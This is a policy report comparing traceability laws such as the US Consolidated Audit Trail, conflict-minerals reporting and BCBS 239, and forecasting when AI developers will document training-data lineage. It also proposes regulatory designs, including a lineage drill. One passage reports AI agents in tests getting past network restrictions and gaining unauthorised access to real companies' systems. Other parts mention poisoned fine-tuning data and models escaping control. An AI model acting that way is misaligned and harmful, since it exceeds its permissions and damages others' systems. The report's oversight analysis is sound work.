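The Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) is the closest of the five to data lineage. This database lets American regulators follow any order for shares or options from the customer's instruction to the trade or cancellation. The SEC proposed it in May 2010, three weeks after the "flash crash", in which share prices plunged and recovered within minutes. Regulators needed months to reconstruct what had happened.

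Suppose a customer asks a broker to buy 1,000 shares. The broker sends 600 to one exchange and passes the other 400 to a second firm, which sends them to another exchange. Each firm and exchange reports its own steps, with order numbers and times in milliseconds, by 8 a.m. the next day. A central system then matches the order numbers at each handoff and gives the whole chain a single ID. The SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026) calls this a "daisy chain approach".

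#### Years of delay

The SEC adopted the rule in 2012 but left the exchanges and FINRA, the brokers' self-regulatory body, to write the plan and build the system. It didn't approve their plan until November 2016, according to the timeline in the SEC's *Rule 613 (Consolidated Audit Trail)* (2017). The exchanges were to start reporting in November 2017, large brokers in November 2018 and small brokers in November 2019.

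According to the SEC's notice in the Federal Register (2020), the exchanges missed the deadlines and then their own proposed extensions. They began sending data in November 2018, a year late and without all the required functions, and replaced their main contractor three months later. Brokers began reporting orders for shares in June 2020.

In May 2020 the SEC changed its approach and made the exchanges publish a detailed plan and quarterly progress reports, which they first had to send to each exchange's chief executive or an equally senior officer. The exchanges had paid for the system themselves and expected to recover much of the cost from brokers. The SEC also set four milestones and reduced the amount the exchanges could recover if they missed one. If they were less than 90 days late, they would lose 25% of what they could recover for that period, and the loss rose in steps to 100%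 at 270 days.

The exchanges met the first three milestones, which covered the order database, but finished the fourth, which required a separate database of customers and accounts, 563 days late, in July 2024. Under the current formula, brokers pay two-thirds of the costs, so the exchanges would lose $326.8 million. CAT LLC's *Request for Exemption from Certain Provisions of the National Market System Plan* (2026), an August letter from the company the exchanges jointly own, asks the SEC to reduce the loss to about $66 million. It argues that the late part accounted for only a fifth of the costs, and that the SEC was already using the order database, for example to uncover a $47 million fraud.

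The exchanges have an interest in this argument, but the facts behind it are useful. The penalty covered every cost up to completion, so each extra month added about $11 million to the exchanges' potential loss. That should have been a strong reason to hurry, but the customer database was still a year and a half late, possibly because the exchanges did not expect to pay in full. When the SEC set the penalties, it said it could grant exemptions for reasonable delays, and the exchanges sent their first request six months before the deadline.

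The three milestones the exchanges met are also weaker evidence that penalties work than they seem. The SEC set the dates after years of delay, when it considered the exchanges' timetable realistic and the first milestone was only about two months away. The order database was finished two years after the last original deadline.

#### Cost and control

In 2016 the SEC expected the system to cost about $55.8 million a year. The first budget for 2025 was over $248 million, and the 2026 budget is about $156 million after cost cuts. Most of the growth comes from trading volume. The plan assumed about 14.6 trillion records a year, but the system took in 154 trillion events in 2024. If records and events are comparable, the cost per million records fell from about $3.80 to $1.60, while the total cost more than quadrupled.

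The exchanges spent much of their delay building the customer database. In February 2025, seven months after they finished it, the SEC stopped requiring names, addresses and birth years for American customers, because it no longer thought the value of this data justified the security risk. It made the change permanent and extended it in January 2026. An investigator who wants to know who placed an order now has to ask the broker separately, mostly through a request system from the 1980s.

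On 20 November 2026 the SEC proposed to repeal the original rule and take over the system. *SEC proposes overhaul of Consolidated Audit Trail to cut costs* (Randall, 2026) reports that Congress would pay for it and that the plan is meant to save more than $100 million a year. Exchanges and brokers would report substantially the same data directly to the SEC or an organisation it chooses. *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (Legis1, 2026) says 29 exchanges and associations now share responsibility for the system, and that comments are due by 25 January 2027. Several large exchanges and trading firms had supported public funding, which would mean they no longer had to pay. But it is also plausible that competitors who jointly own a system, and expect others to pay for most of it, will manage its costs badly.

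### Where did the minerals come from?

The conflict minerals rule makes companies work backwards from a finished product, whereas the CAT records each step as it happens. Armed groups in the eastern Democratic Republic of Congo (DRC) earn money from mines, so in 2010 Congress told the SEC to make listed companies report on the tin, tungsten, tantalum and gold in their products. A company first asks which country the minerals came from, usually by sending questionnaires to its suppliers, who ask their own suppliers. If the minerals may have come from the DRC or a neighbouring country, the company has to investigate their source and who handled them along the way.

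The first reports were due in June 2014, and 1,321 companies filed that year. Companies have since become better at the easier question of which country their minerals came from. The share of all filers that could not determine this fell from 67% in 2014 to 27% in 2018, according to FreightWaves' *GAO releases yearly report on conflict minerals regulation compliance*.

They have made much less progress on the harder task of confirming where the minerals came from. Of the companies that investigated further in 2018, an estimated 61% could not confirm the source. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, reviewed the 2022 filings in *Conflict Minerals*. It put the share at 53% and found that the results of companies' inquiries had changed little since 2015. GAO's next review, also titled *Conflict Minerals*, put the share at 62% for the 2023 filings.

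GAO blames obstacles such as smuggling, especially of gold. Smelters also combine ore from many mines, and nobody can then tell from the metal which mine it came from. A company at the end of the chain depends on records that miners and traders may have forged or never made.

The rule also gives companies little reason to investigate further. According to Kavanagh's *Some US companies not filing conflict-mineral reports, GAO says*, a company that finds its purchases supported armed groups faces no sanction and only has to report it. Companies need an outside audit only if they call their products "DRC conflict free". In a 2016 report, GAO warned that Congress lacked information on how accurate the audits and companies' other investigations were.

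In 2012 the SEC expected companies to spend $3 billion to $4 billion on the reports at the start and $207 million to $609 million a year afterwards. It has since relaxed enforcement, after a court found that part of the rule violated companies' freedom of speech. Companies still had to file by 1 June 2026, but enforcement remained relaxed for some of the provisions on deeper investigation, according to Skadden's *Conflict Minerals Disclosures Due June 1, 2026* (2026).

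### Which features go with faster compliance?

| Mandate | Shared identifier | Records | If the record is missing | Outside check | Scope | Can a company comply alone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEI | Yes | New | No trade, in EU markets | Issuer checks official registers | Narrow | Yes |
| Section 404 | Not needed | New tests of existing systems | Incomplete annual report | Yearly audit at larger companies | Limited to controls over the accounts | Yes |
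| Medicines | Yes | New | No sale, once exemptions end | Buyer checks the seller's data | Fixed list of fields | No |
| CAT | Yes | New | Trade goes ahead | Central system looks for errors | Fixed list of events, in huge numbers | No |
| Conflict minerals | No | Reconstructed | Sale goes ahead | Rarely | Open-ended, back to the mine | No |
| BCBS 239 | Often several per bank | Mostly reconstructed | Business goes ahead | Supervisor | Open-ended | Mostly |

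The medicines law and the CAT both have a shared identifier, and both ran years late, so an identifier does not guarantee speed. But tracing may be impossible without one. The CAT can link a broker's report to an exchange's only because the order numbers match, while a bar of gold has no number linking it to its mine.

Requiring new records seems to affect whether the work is ever finished more than how soon it starts. Once brokers report every order, the record of new orders is complete, and nobody has to reconstruct orders from 2015. The two mandates that rely mainly on reconstruction are conflict minerals and BCBS 239, and much of the work on each was still unfinished a decade later.

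Blocking transactions worked well for the legal entity identifier (LEI), where a client without a code could get one in days and a refused trade did little harm. It worked badly for medicines, because missing records took longer to obtain and blocking a transaction did more harm. This suggests that a regulator should block transactions only if a company can quickly obtain the missing record by itself.

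The evidence on whether outside checks help is mixed. Yearly audits under section 404 coincided with a falling failure rate, while under the conflict minerals rule, which rarely requires an audit, many companies have reported that they could not determine where their minerals came from. But supervisors have checked banks' risk data for a decade, and banks have improved slowly. The evidence on whether a narrow scope helps is also mixed. Medicines and the LEI both need only a short, fixed list of facts, yet medicines took months and the LEI has taken years.

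Whether a company can comply alone best separates the fast cases from the slow ones. A company can get an LEI or hire an auditor without waiting for its competitors and suppliers, but a pharmacy can't receive data that its wholesaler doesn't send. Banks are an exception, because they were years late even though most of the data they need is inside their own group. A large bank has many separate systems, so it may be more like a supply chain than a single firm.

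These comparisons can prove very little. Suppose that none of the six features in the table affected speed, and that each law had or lacked each feature by the toss of a coin. The chance that a given feature would separate the two fast laws perfectly from the three slow ones is 2/2⁵, or 1 in 16. The chance that at least one of six features would do so is

1 − (15/16)⁶ ≈ 0.32

or almost one in three. Being able to comply alone is also a feature that stands out only after one has seen the results, which makes the match less impressive.

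The outcomes also differ in kind. They are numbers of codes for the LEI, a completed audit for section 404 and a working system for the CAT. Lawmakers may also have set strict deadlines and penalties where they expected the work to be easy. If so, the ease of the work would explain both the strictness and the speed. A fairer test would follow many companies under one law, some with a shared identifier or a yearly audit and some without. The small companies exempt from the section 404 audit come closest to such a comparison group, but they differ from large companies in many other ways.

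## What does the banking record predict for AI developers?

Six traceability laws, counting BCBS 239, are too few for us to work out why some succeed and others run late. We can still use them to make a forecast, just as someone who has seen most similar projects overrun can expect the next one to overrun without knowing exactly why.

### Forecasting from similar cases

In reference-class forecasting, a planner predicts how a project will go from how similar projects went. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky described the basis of the method in 1979. Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, divides it into three steps:

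1. Choose a class of past projects, broad enough to give meaningful statistics but narrow enough to resemble the new one.
2. Find out how those projects turned out, including any that failed.
3. Place the new project within that range of outcomes.

The British Treasury also recommends adjusting the result for whatever is unusual about the new project.

Kahneman's own example is a team writing a school curriculum in Israel. Its members estimated they would need 18 to 30 months. Then someone asked the team's most experienced member how long comparable teams had taken. He recalled that about 40% had given up and the rest had needed seven to ten years. The team carried on anyway and finished after eight years, and schools rarely used the curriculum.

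A forecaster can also combine a team's own estimate with the record. *Distributional Reference Class Forecasting of Corporate Sales Growth With Multiple Reference Variables* (2024) describes moving a forecast towards the class average, by an amount that depends on how predictable such outcomes are. In its simplest form:

forecast = r × own estimate + (1 − r) × class average

Here r is 1 if such estimates are always right and 0 if they are useless. The curriculum team's middle estimate was 24 months, and the teams that finished took about 102 months. If r is 0.2, the forecast is 0.2 × 24 + 0.8 × 102 ≈ 86 months, or just over seven years.

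The method cannot predict an outcome outside all past experience, and Flyvbjerg concedes that a good reference class is harder to find for new and unfamiliar technologies. Any project also belongs to many classes, which may give different forecasts. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach called this the problem of the reference class in 1949. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026), which quotes him, argues that it isn't really a problem, because people construct probabilities in any case. But a forecaster still has to choose a class, and the choice matters a great deal here.

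A forecaster could start from almost no chance, better than even, or one in three, depending on which past cases they use and what they count as success. About 6% of the largest banks were fully compliant nine and a half years after the Basel Committee published its principles. Most of the same banks were at least "largely compliant" by then, though the typical bank had still fallen short of that after four years. Two of the six traceability laws were working within about six months of their deadlines.

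*Taboo "Outside View"*, an essay published by the Center on Long-Term Risk, warns that people now use "outside view", the usual name for this kind of reasoning, for so many things that the term is easy to abuse. It would be an abuse of that kind to conclude that AI developers will be slow just because banks were. The lenient measure is a better starting point, since a regulator would probably accept an AI developer's records with minor gaps. The banks' record suggests that most firms fall short of that measure after three years but meet it within ten.

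### What is likely to carry over

AI developers will probably underestimate the work. Flyvbjerg reports that rail projects cost 45% more than forecast on average, and that cost forecasts for transport projects had not improved in 70 years. If poor data were the main cause, the errors would go in both directions and shrink as methods improved. He therefore blames honest optimism and strategic misrepresentation, in which managers deliberately give low estimates to get a project approved. He finds the same pattern in museums, power plants and IT systems. Banks also nearly always forecast completion dates that were too early. Both causes could lead an AI developer to promise a regulator too early a date.

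AI developers will probably also rate themselves higher than an outside assessor would, as banks did. The gap between banks' ratings and their supervisors' was found only because supervisors did their own assessments. Most AI rules rely on developers to describe their own data, so a similar gap could go unmeasured for longer.

AI developers will probably produce documents before they are able to use them. In 2020 the Basel Committee reported that banks had greatly improved their data dictionaries and made substantial progress on governance, such as naming data owners, but that nine banks still needed significant work on their systems. A bank can write a data dictionary without changing its software, but it can't integrate its systems without changing programs that people are using. The Leap Journal (2026), a policy blog, distinguishes rules about how a firm must operate from rules about its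 results. Firms can satisfy the first kind with paperwork for some time.

OpenAI has already had a similar experience with its security logs. Between May and July 2026, AI agents in its internal tests got past network restrictions and broke into parts of OpenAI's and Hugging Face's systems. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) reports that engineers noticed some of the unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand its significance until an audit in July.

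Whether developers are still working to meet a demand after its deadline depends on how the regulator words it. In 2023 the Basel Committee wrote that every bank, including the two that had fully complied, needed more work to reach or maintain full compliance. A bank's systems keep changing, so its record of data lineage is never finished. A released AI model's weights, however, are fixed, so a developer can finish listing the datasets behind one version and move on to the next. But a demand for "adequate data governance" would have no such end point, and developers would probably still be working on it in ten years.

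### Where developers have an advantage

A leading developer's data mostly passes through programs its own engineers wrote within the past few years. Those engineers can often still explain the programs, which may already keep logs. Developers can also use tools such as DVC and lakeFS, which Cesarano and Monperrus describe. These tools save a permanent reference to a dataset in a particular state, so a training run can record exactly which version it used.

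Developers can also search such records quickly. Rosenbacke and colleagues recount that, after OpenAI disclosed its incident, Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts of its own tests and found three cases, and later a fourth, in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. The transcripts recorded tests rather than training data, but few banks could have searched their spreadsheets as thoroughly.

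Money should not be an obstacle for the largest companies. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate that Anthropic signed agreements for up to $517 billion of computing power in the eleven months to August 2026. McKinsey expected an average G-SIB to invest $230 million in its risk and finance data, which is less than 0.05% of that amount. A regulator could also get to know each leading developer's systems well, because there are only about ten such developers.

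AI developers' biggest advantage over banks is probably that AI can do much of the work. When a model writes a new filter, it can also write the code that logs the filter's decisions and a test that every page keeps its identifier. Banks had to find scarce specialists for such tasks. As at banks, AI saves less work outside the code.

### Where they are worse off

Data pipelines also change faster in AI than in banking. Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, puts the AI capability cycle at weeks to a few quarters, compared with several years for the credit cycle in banking. If a developer overhauls its data pipeline every six months, it will do so six times during a three-year documentation project. The project can succeed only if engineers build record-keeping into each new pipeline from the start, because a separate team would always be documenting the previous one.

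A developer that collects web data, such as a forum post, may not know who wrote it, whether that person copied it, or who could give permission to use it, even with a perfect record of its address and date. Banks rarely have this problem. If a loan record looks wrong, for example, the bank can ask the lending desk that entered it.

Developers also build models using other models, often from other companies, and may be unable to see when those models change. Cesarano and Monperrus give the example of GPT-4, whose accuracy at identifying prime numbers in one test fell from 84% to 51% over three months. Users had no public list of changes and no way to choose the earlier version. A company that used GPT-4 to generate training data during those months could have recorded "GPT-4" as the source without knowing which version it had used.

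The most serious disadvantage is that a detailed record can become evidence against the company that keeps it. Courts can order companies to hand over internal records, so confidentiality offers only partial protection. Suppose complete lineage would make a developer 2 percentage points more likely to lose a €10 billion copyright claim, for an expected cost of €200 million. If the fine for having no lineage is €600 million, keeping lineage is cheaper only if the chance of being fined is more than one in three.

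A developer that licensed nearly all its training data has the opposite incentive, since it could use the same record to show that a particular book was never in its data. Cesarano and Monperrus add that some licences forbid disclosure and that training methods may be trade secrets. Banks also face lawsuits, but a record of how they calculate their exposure rarely gives outsiders grounds to sue.

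### Is finance a good model for overseeing AI?

Several authors want AI oversight to copy bank supervision. Conti-Brown and Werbach (2026), two Wharton professors, wrote in The Wall Street Journal that bank supervision "offers the best framework" for the most advanced AI labs. They argued that banks are too complex for legislation alone and change too quickly for one-time approval. *Experts Everywhere* (2026), a blog post attacking the proposal, fairly objects that supervisors with access to the banks still missed the problems behind the failures of spring 2023. Tarullo (2026), in *Is Bank Supervision Fit for Purpose?*, counts three of those failures among the four largest in American history by nominal assets.

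In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, Wills argues in more detail for supervision, which he defines as broad powers to gather information combined with discretion to act on it. He thinks this suits a field where regulators cannot yet write good rules. *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, likewise argues that periodic inspections and standard reports are not enough for fast-moving industries. Wills admits that companies may not know how to comply under a flexible regime. This happened with BCBS 239, when banks that had mapped their systems learned that the ECB wanted every field mapped.

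Other proposals copy FINRA, the self-regulator for American brokers. In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called for a similar standards body for AI, funded by the leading labs and with independent experts on its board (Fortune, 2026). *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) supports the idea and proposes that the body's examiners audit how developers select data and train models. Such audits would give developers a much stronger reason to keep accurate records than a form they fill in themselves.

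The Cato Institute, an American libertarian think tank, objects that self-regulation did not last in finance. In 1934 Congress left stock exchanges to govern themselves, with the SEC able to step in, but in 1975 it gave the SEC far more power over them. Cato would prefer several specialised private evaluators, with government agencies keeping the power to compel and punish. Financial oversight has tended to tighten, which is relevant to a forecast whichever design one prefers. AI developers may meet the standard of 2026 and still fall short of the one examiners apply in 2032.

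Other objections concern measurement. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy (2026), in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, write that there is no settled science of testing advanced models. Mehta, who proposes bank-style safety buffers for AI, concedes that capability has no equivalent of a balance sheet and that applying banking ratios to AI could give false assurance.

These objections are strong for capabilities but weaker for training data, which an auditor can partly reconcile like accounts. If 10 billion pages enter a filter and 4 billion come out, the log should list 6 billion rejections. Programs that split, merge or rewrite pages complicate the count, but a developer can record those operations too.

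Taking the comparison too literally is also a risk. The Systemic Risk Centre (2025) warns bank supervisors against treating AI as "close enough" to ordinary software or models to fit their existing rules. INSEAD Knowledge, a business school's magazine, describes real similarities, such as opaque models that executives barely understand, but argues that regulators know even less about AI than they did about finance.

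The disagreement is mostly about whether AI regulators should copy finance. Whether AI developers will repeat the banks' delays is a separate question. Even if banking is a poor model to copy, it could still be a good guide to how long large companies take to document their data. If AI regulators do know less than bank supervisors did, developers may comply less than the banks did while reporting higher compliance.

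### Objections to the comparison

One could object that BCBS 239 is a single case, however many banks it covered. The banks all faced the same text, the same financial conditions and overlapping groups of supervisors, so their results are not independent. Statisticians estimate how many independent cases such a group is worth with the formula

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

where n is the number of banks and ρ measures how closely their results go together, from 0 to 1. If ρ is 0.5, 31 banks are worth 31/16, or about two independent cases. If it is 0.1, they are worth about eight. The true value is unknown, but the objection is clearly right that 31 banks give much less evidence than the number suggests. The other five laws help a little. The proper response is to keep the forecasts well away from 0% and 100%.

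The largest banks are also unusually complex. A company such as Anthropic has no foreign lending subsidiaries with forty-year-old systems, but several leading developers belong to Google, Microsoft and Meta, which are as large as any bank and have acquired many companies. AI pipelines aren't simple either. Cesarano and Monperrus examined 48 open-source projects that a typical AI system might use and found that the projects and all the software they depend on contained about 392 million lines of code. Most of that code never changes the training data, so the figure overstates the difficulty of tracing lineage, but it suggests that even a young company can have complicated systems.

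Full compliance is arguably too strict a measure, so the forecasts below use the more lenient standard of being largely compliant. Banks still needed years beyond the deadline to meet it.

Finally, AI companies are younger than banks, but this helps them more with future models than with existing data. If a contractor assembled a dataset in 2023 and never recorded where it came from, documenting it now may be harder than documenting a loan system from 1985, because the bank still has the loan system's code. If developers keep using old datasets in new models, the new models' records will have the same gaps.

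### Four forecasts

The probabilities below are this report's own judgement. They are rough, and a difference of ten points between two of them means little.

| Demand | Most leading developers comply by December 2029 | By December 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| A published summary of sources | 70% | 90% |
| An accurate inventory of datasets for each model version | 50% | 85% |
| Record-level lineage from source to model | 15% | 50% |
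| Tracing a behaviour to its data | 5% | 25% |

"Most leading developers" means at least six of the ten companies whose general-purpose models have the most users. A company complies if an independent examiner with full access would find only minor gaps, which is roughly what a rating of 3 means for a bank. The forecasts cover models released after a demand takes effect. They assume that the EU, or another market too large to leave, will soon make each demand binding and be able to fine companies that ignore it.

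#### A published summary of sources

This demand most resembles the laws that worked quickly, because the content is fixed and a company can produce it alone. Most of the best-known developers have already published something, but it lacks specific items, such as crawled domains and dataset versions, which they could probably add within weeks. The main doubt is whether they want to, given the risk of lawsuits.

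A fine for leaving a single field empty would raise the three-year figure to about 85%. Either a court ruling that a list of sources is a trade secret or another postponement by EU lawmakers would lower it to perhaps 40%.

#### An accurate inventory of datasets per model version

The banks' record alone would suggest a figure well below 50% after three years. The figure for developers should be higher because versioning tools exist, each inventory has an end point, and a confidential file carries less legal risk than a public one. An inventory is also more like a bank's data dictionary, which improved early, than like full lineage.

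The forecast is no higher than 50% because the inventory has to be accurate. Many developers could produce one by next year, but it might leave out a dataset that a contractor mixed in or the model that generated the synthetic data. Checking inventories against training logs would raise the forecast, because developers would find omissions before an examiner did. More training on other companies' models would lower it.

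#### Record-level lineage from source to model

The closest banking equivalent is attribute-level lineage, which many banks still found difficult in 2026. Logging each page takes little computing power, and AI can write much of the code, so a determined developer could probably do it for a new model within two years. Most have little reason to, because the record would be most useful to people suing them and no current law requires it. If no law ever does, the probabilities fall to about 5% by 2029 and 25% by 2036.

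The ten-year figure is much higher because developers will have rebuilt their pipelines many times by then, and can add the record during a rebuild. They may also want the record so they can find and remove data that caused unwanted model behavior. Court rulings or licensing deals that settled the copyright disputes would help more than any new technology, because they would make the record less dangerous to keep. A large judgment based on a developer's own logs would make keeping it more dangerous.

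#### Tracing a behaviour to its data

To comply, a developer would have to identify the training records that caused most of the answers an examiner picked, then confirm the result by training without those records. Banks offer almost no guidance here because a bank figure, unlike a model's answer, has a definite set of inputs. Flyvbjerg thinks a good reference class is hard to find for unfamiliar technology like this, so the forecast rests mainly on the limited accuracy of today's attribution methods.

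Those methods could improve quickly, especially if AI does much of the research, and the estimate of 25% by 2036 already includes that possibility. If one of them worked on a leading model and retraining confirmed the result, that would justify at least doubling the estimate. Developers could also make the task easier by having models look up facts in stored documents, which are easier to trace than training data. That would help trace many factual answers, but not a habit such as flattery, which a model may have learned from millions of examples.

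## Which design choices could avoid the same delay?

How soon developers comply will depend partly on what regulators ask for and how they check it. At least eight design choices in a traceability rule could shorten the delay. Regulators have hardly tried any of them on AI training data, so most of the evidence comes from banks and the other traceability laws.

### Define the finished product before setting a deadline

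Banks never had an agreed way to prove they had finished, and the ECB demanded lineage for every important data field only years after the deadline. In 2023 the Basel Committee was still advising banks to write down which reports, models and indicators its principles covered. It also reminded supervisors to tell banks when supervisory expectations changed.

An AI regulator could start by publishing one task and the standard for a correct answer. The task might be to list, within five working days, every model version trained on a dataset that the regulator names. Developers would then have, say, 18 months from the day the regulator publishes the final test. The EU instead set compliance dates for high-risk AI systems before the technical standards existed, and had to pass another law to postpone those dates. Defining the test first is probably the most useful of the eight choices, and one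 of the easiest. The main drawback is that it requires a year or two of trials with a few developers, during which nobody has to comply.

Companies that gain from delay could prolong the argument over the test. To prevent this, lawmakers could write a simple fallback test into the law, to apply if the regulator has not finished its own by a set date.

Regulators may also know too little to write a good test. The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that talk of auditing AI companies is premature. Companies rarely make standardised claims about risk that anyone can check, and there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. These gaps are a good reason not to set a pass mark for such risks yet, but a much weaker objection to a test of lineage, because whether a dataset was in a training run is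 a yes-or-no question.

### Limit lineage to the data behind a stated risk

The ECB made detailed lineage feasible for banks, in principle, by limiting it to key risk indicators and the data behind them. For AI, the data that needs detailed lineage depends on the risk. Suppose a developer trains a model on 10 billion web pages, then fine-tunes it on 20 million examples from contractors. The contractors' examples are about 0.2% of the records, but a small amount of bad fine-tuning data can change how a model behaves on unrelated subjects. A rule about poisoned data could therefore require a record for each fine-tuning example and only a list of datasets for the web pages, while a rule about copyright would require detailed records of the web pages too.

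Nobody knows in advance which data will matter. The stage of training and the supplier are safer criteria for defining the scope than how dangerous the content appears, which Anthropic's experiment with harmless-looking training data suggests a regulator should not rely on. The regulator should also set the minimum scope itself, because banks that chose a narrow scope could call themselves compliant despite serious data problems.

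A narrow scope disadvantages anyone outside it. Under the rule about poisoned data, the local newspaper could learn that a developer had used a certain web archive, but not whether its article had passed the filters.

### Start with new training runs and record them automatically

Much of the banks' work was finding out what old systems did. A rule that applies first to new training runs would avoid most of that work, and the older models would soon be retired, because developers replace models far more often than banks replace loan systems. For example, a developer that releases four versions a year and retires each after two years has eight in service. Half of them would have full records one year after the rule took effect, and all of them would after two.

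Automatic capture keeps the record current without relying on anyone's memory. Nakrani found that tamper-evident logging took 93 times as long as adding a plain entry to a list, but still only a tiny fraction of a second per event. The log can also store a document's hash instead of its text, so an examiner can confirm which file a developer used while confidential material stays out of the log.

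Nakrani's tool relies on people to record events honestly. An engineer who copies a folder by hand may bypass the log. A developer could close this gap by making its training software reject any dataset that has no registered identifier. Like the EU's ban on trading for clients without an LEI, this rule should work because registration is quick and doesn't depend on anyone else. It would occasionally delay engineers, and they would need a logged override for emergencies.

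Exempting old models also gives developers a reason to keep using them or to build new models from them. The exemption should therefore end when an old dataset or model is used in a new training run. The developer may be unable to find out where the data came from, but it can save a fixed copy, register it and mark its origin as unknown. Open models are harder to deal with because people can keep using downloaded copies indefinitely.

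### A fire drill for AI

When researchers found images of child abuse in LAION-5B, nobody could list all the models trained on it. A fire drill would show, before the next such case, whether a developer could list which of its own models were trained on a given dataset.

According to the Basel Committee, some banks found regular drills useful for practising how to balance speed, accuracy and completeness, and banks have also said that running their own drills is valuable. But some reports in the ECB's 2016 drill took at least 40 working days. A limit of five working days is therefore demanding, and the first drill should be a trial without penalties.

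#### The notice and the answer

Suppose a contractor sold a developer 200,000 customer-service conversations for fine-tuning, and a regulator learns that an attacker had altered some of them. The developer has 40 model versions, including some that only its own staff use. At 9 a.m. on a Monday, the regulator sends a notice with the dataset's name, the supplier, the hash of each file and 500 sample records. The samples are there in case the developer has a copy under another name. By 5 p.m. on Friday, the developer must submit:

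1. a list of every copy of the dataset and every dataset made from it, such as a filtered version;
2. a list of all 40 model versions, each marked "trained on the data", "descended from a model trained on the data", "not exposed" or "unknown";
3. the training run, the number of examples used and the log entries for each exposed version;
4. the products and customers that use each exposed version;
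5. a statement from a named executive that the answer is complete apart from any gaps it lists.

The developer fills in the second list by following the links in its records forwards from the dataset. Say it trained three versions on the conversations, distilled five smaller models from those three, and fine-tuned two more on synthetic text generated by one of the three. Ten versions are then exposed, although only three were trained on the conversations directly.

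The search itself should be quick. Nakrani's tool took 0.11 seconds to retrieve everything upstream of the last event in a chain of 100,000, and a forward search follows the same links in the other direction. Most of the week would probably be spent looking for unregistered copies and asking teams about manual steps.

#### How the regulator checks it

The most dangerous mistake is to mark an exposed version as "not exposed", because the version then stays in use. The regulator can look for such mistakes in several ways.

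It can first compare the developer's list of versions with the models the developer sells and with the log hashes the developer has been sending to an outside body. These checks make it hard for the developer to drop a version from the list or rewrite the log after the notice arrives.

An examiner can then search the training data of versions marked "not exposed" for the file hashes and sample records. For a distilled model, she checks which model wrote its training examples. Suppose the developer missed three of the ten exposed versions, so that 33 versions are marked "not exposed" and three of those are wrong. If she checks ten of the 33 at random, the chance that she finds at least one mistake is

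1 − (23 × 22 × 21) / (33 × 32 × 31) ≈ 0.68

or 68%. If software can search all 33, she doesn't need to rely on chance.

Some drills should also use a harmless dataset whose route an outside assessor has already recorded. The regulator can then check the developer's answer against that record.

#### What counts as failure

A developer passes if it answers on time and finds every exposed version, and if at least 80% of the versions it lists as exposed really are. It may answer "unknown" only for versions it trained before the rule took effect. The 80% threshold is a guess that trials could improve.

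| Developer's answer | Exposed versions found | Listed versions really exposed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 versions, on Friday | 10 of 10 | 10 of 12 (83%) | Pass |
| 9 versions, on Friday | 9 of 10 | 9 of 9 (100%) | Fail: one exposed version stays in use |
| All 40 versions, on Friday | 10 of 10 | 10 of 40 (25%) | Fail: the developer has not traced anything |
| The correct 10, a week late | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 (100%) | Fail: late |

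Without the 80% condition, a developer with no records could pass by listing everything.

Drills take fairly little staff time. If ten employees spend a week on each of two drills a year, the developer uses 100 working days of staff time. If each drill takes three examiners two weeks, testing ten developers twice a year needs fewer than three full-time examiners.

Firms will prepare for the test, and most of that preparation is what the regulator wants. But a developer might build a fast search for a few well-known datasets and neglect the rest. So the regulator can vary the request, asking about a website one time and a contractor or a model that generated synthetic text the next.

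A drill would not reveal a false licence or a training run that the developer kept out of its logs. The regulator could look for hidden runs by comparing the logs with the developer's use of computing power. If the developer's data centres supplied 100 million chip-hours for training and the logged runs account for 80 million, it should have to explain the other 20 million.

### Penalties and publication

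Bank supervisors could impose strong penalties but rarely did. With a schedule of penalties fixed in advance, an AI regulator wouldn't have to decide after each failure whether to get tougher. A first failure might lead to a second drill within 60 days, a step mild enough that a regulator would take it. A second failure might lead to a daily charge until the developer passes, and a third to a ban on releasing new models in that market until it passes.

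The evidence for setting penalties in advance is mixed. American stock exchanges faced a published schedule of financial losses for lateness but still missed one milestone for their audit trail by 563 days, possibly because they expected an exemption. A law should therefore list the few acceptable excuses in advance. Even with that list, the regulator will lose some discretion and sometimes penalise a harmless delay.

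Companies also have to believe that the regulator would take the last step. American regulators could not enforce the medicines law on time without keeping genuine medicines from patients. Similarly, businesses that depend on an AI model would suffer if a regulator suddenly withdrew it. A ban on new releases does less harm because existing models stay available.

Publishing each developer's results would let customers and investors add to the pressure. Supervisors keep banks' ratings confidential, and disclosing a bad one could start a run. AI developers have no depositors, so publishing their results wouldn't carry that risk. The regulator could publish how long each developer took, how many exposed versions it missed and how many it marked "unknown", without naming its datasets.

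There is little evidence that publication would speed up compliance. More developers published training-data summaries after the AI Accountability Lab began to grade them by name, but they also began to face the threat of EU fines at about the same time. Publication could also backfire if a developer that admits its gaps looks worse than one that hides them. A gap that an examiner discovers should therefore count against the developer much more than one the developer declared.

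### Should the law protect honest records?

A developer that keeps good records may create evidence for people who want to sue it. In the earlier example, keeping complete lineage made sense only if the chance of a fine for not having it was above one in three. If legal protection cut the extra risk of losing the copyright claim from 2 percentage points to half a point, that threshold would fall to one in twelve.

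American aviation offers a partial precedent. Since the 1970s, pilots have been able to report safety problems to a confidential system run by NASA. The aviation regulator generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it within ten days and it involved no crime or accident. But those reports rarely contain evidence that someone else needs to claim compensation, whereas a developer's log might be a newspaper's only proof that the developer copied its work.

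Protecting only the answers a developer prepares for a drill would be fairer to the newspaper but would achieve little, because the newspaper's lawyers could still ask for the underlying log. It might be better to make missing records risky too. If a developer trained a model after the rule took effect and did not keep the required log, a court could presume that the disputed work was in the training data. Not keeping a log would then give the developer no advantage in court and leave the newspaper no worse off. Because this would be hard on a developer that lost its records by accident, developers should be able to rebut the presumption with other evidence. Of the eight choices, legal protection has the least evidence behind it.

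### Who should check?

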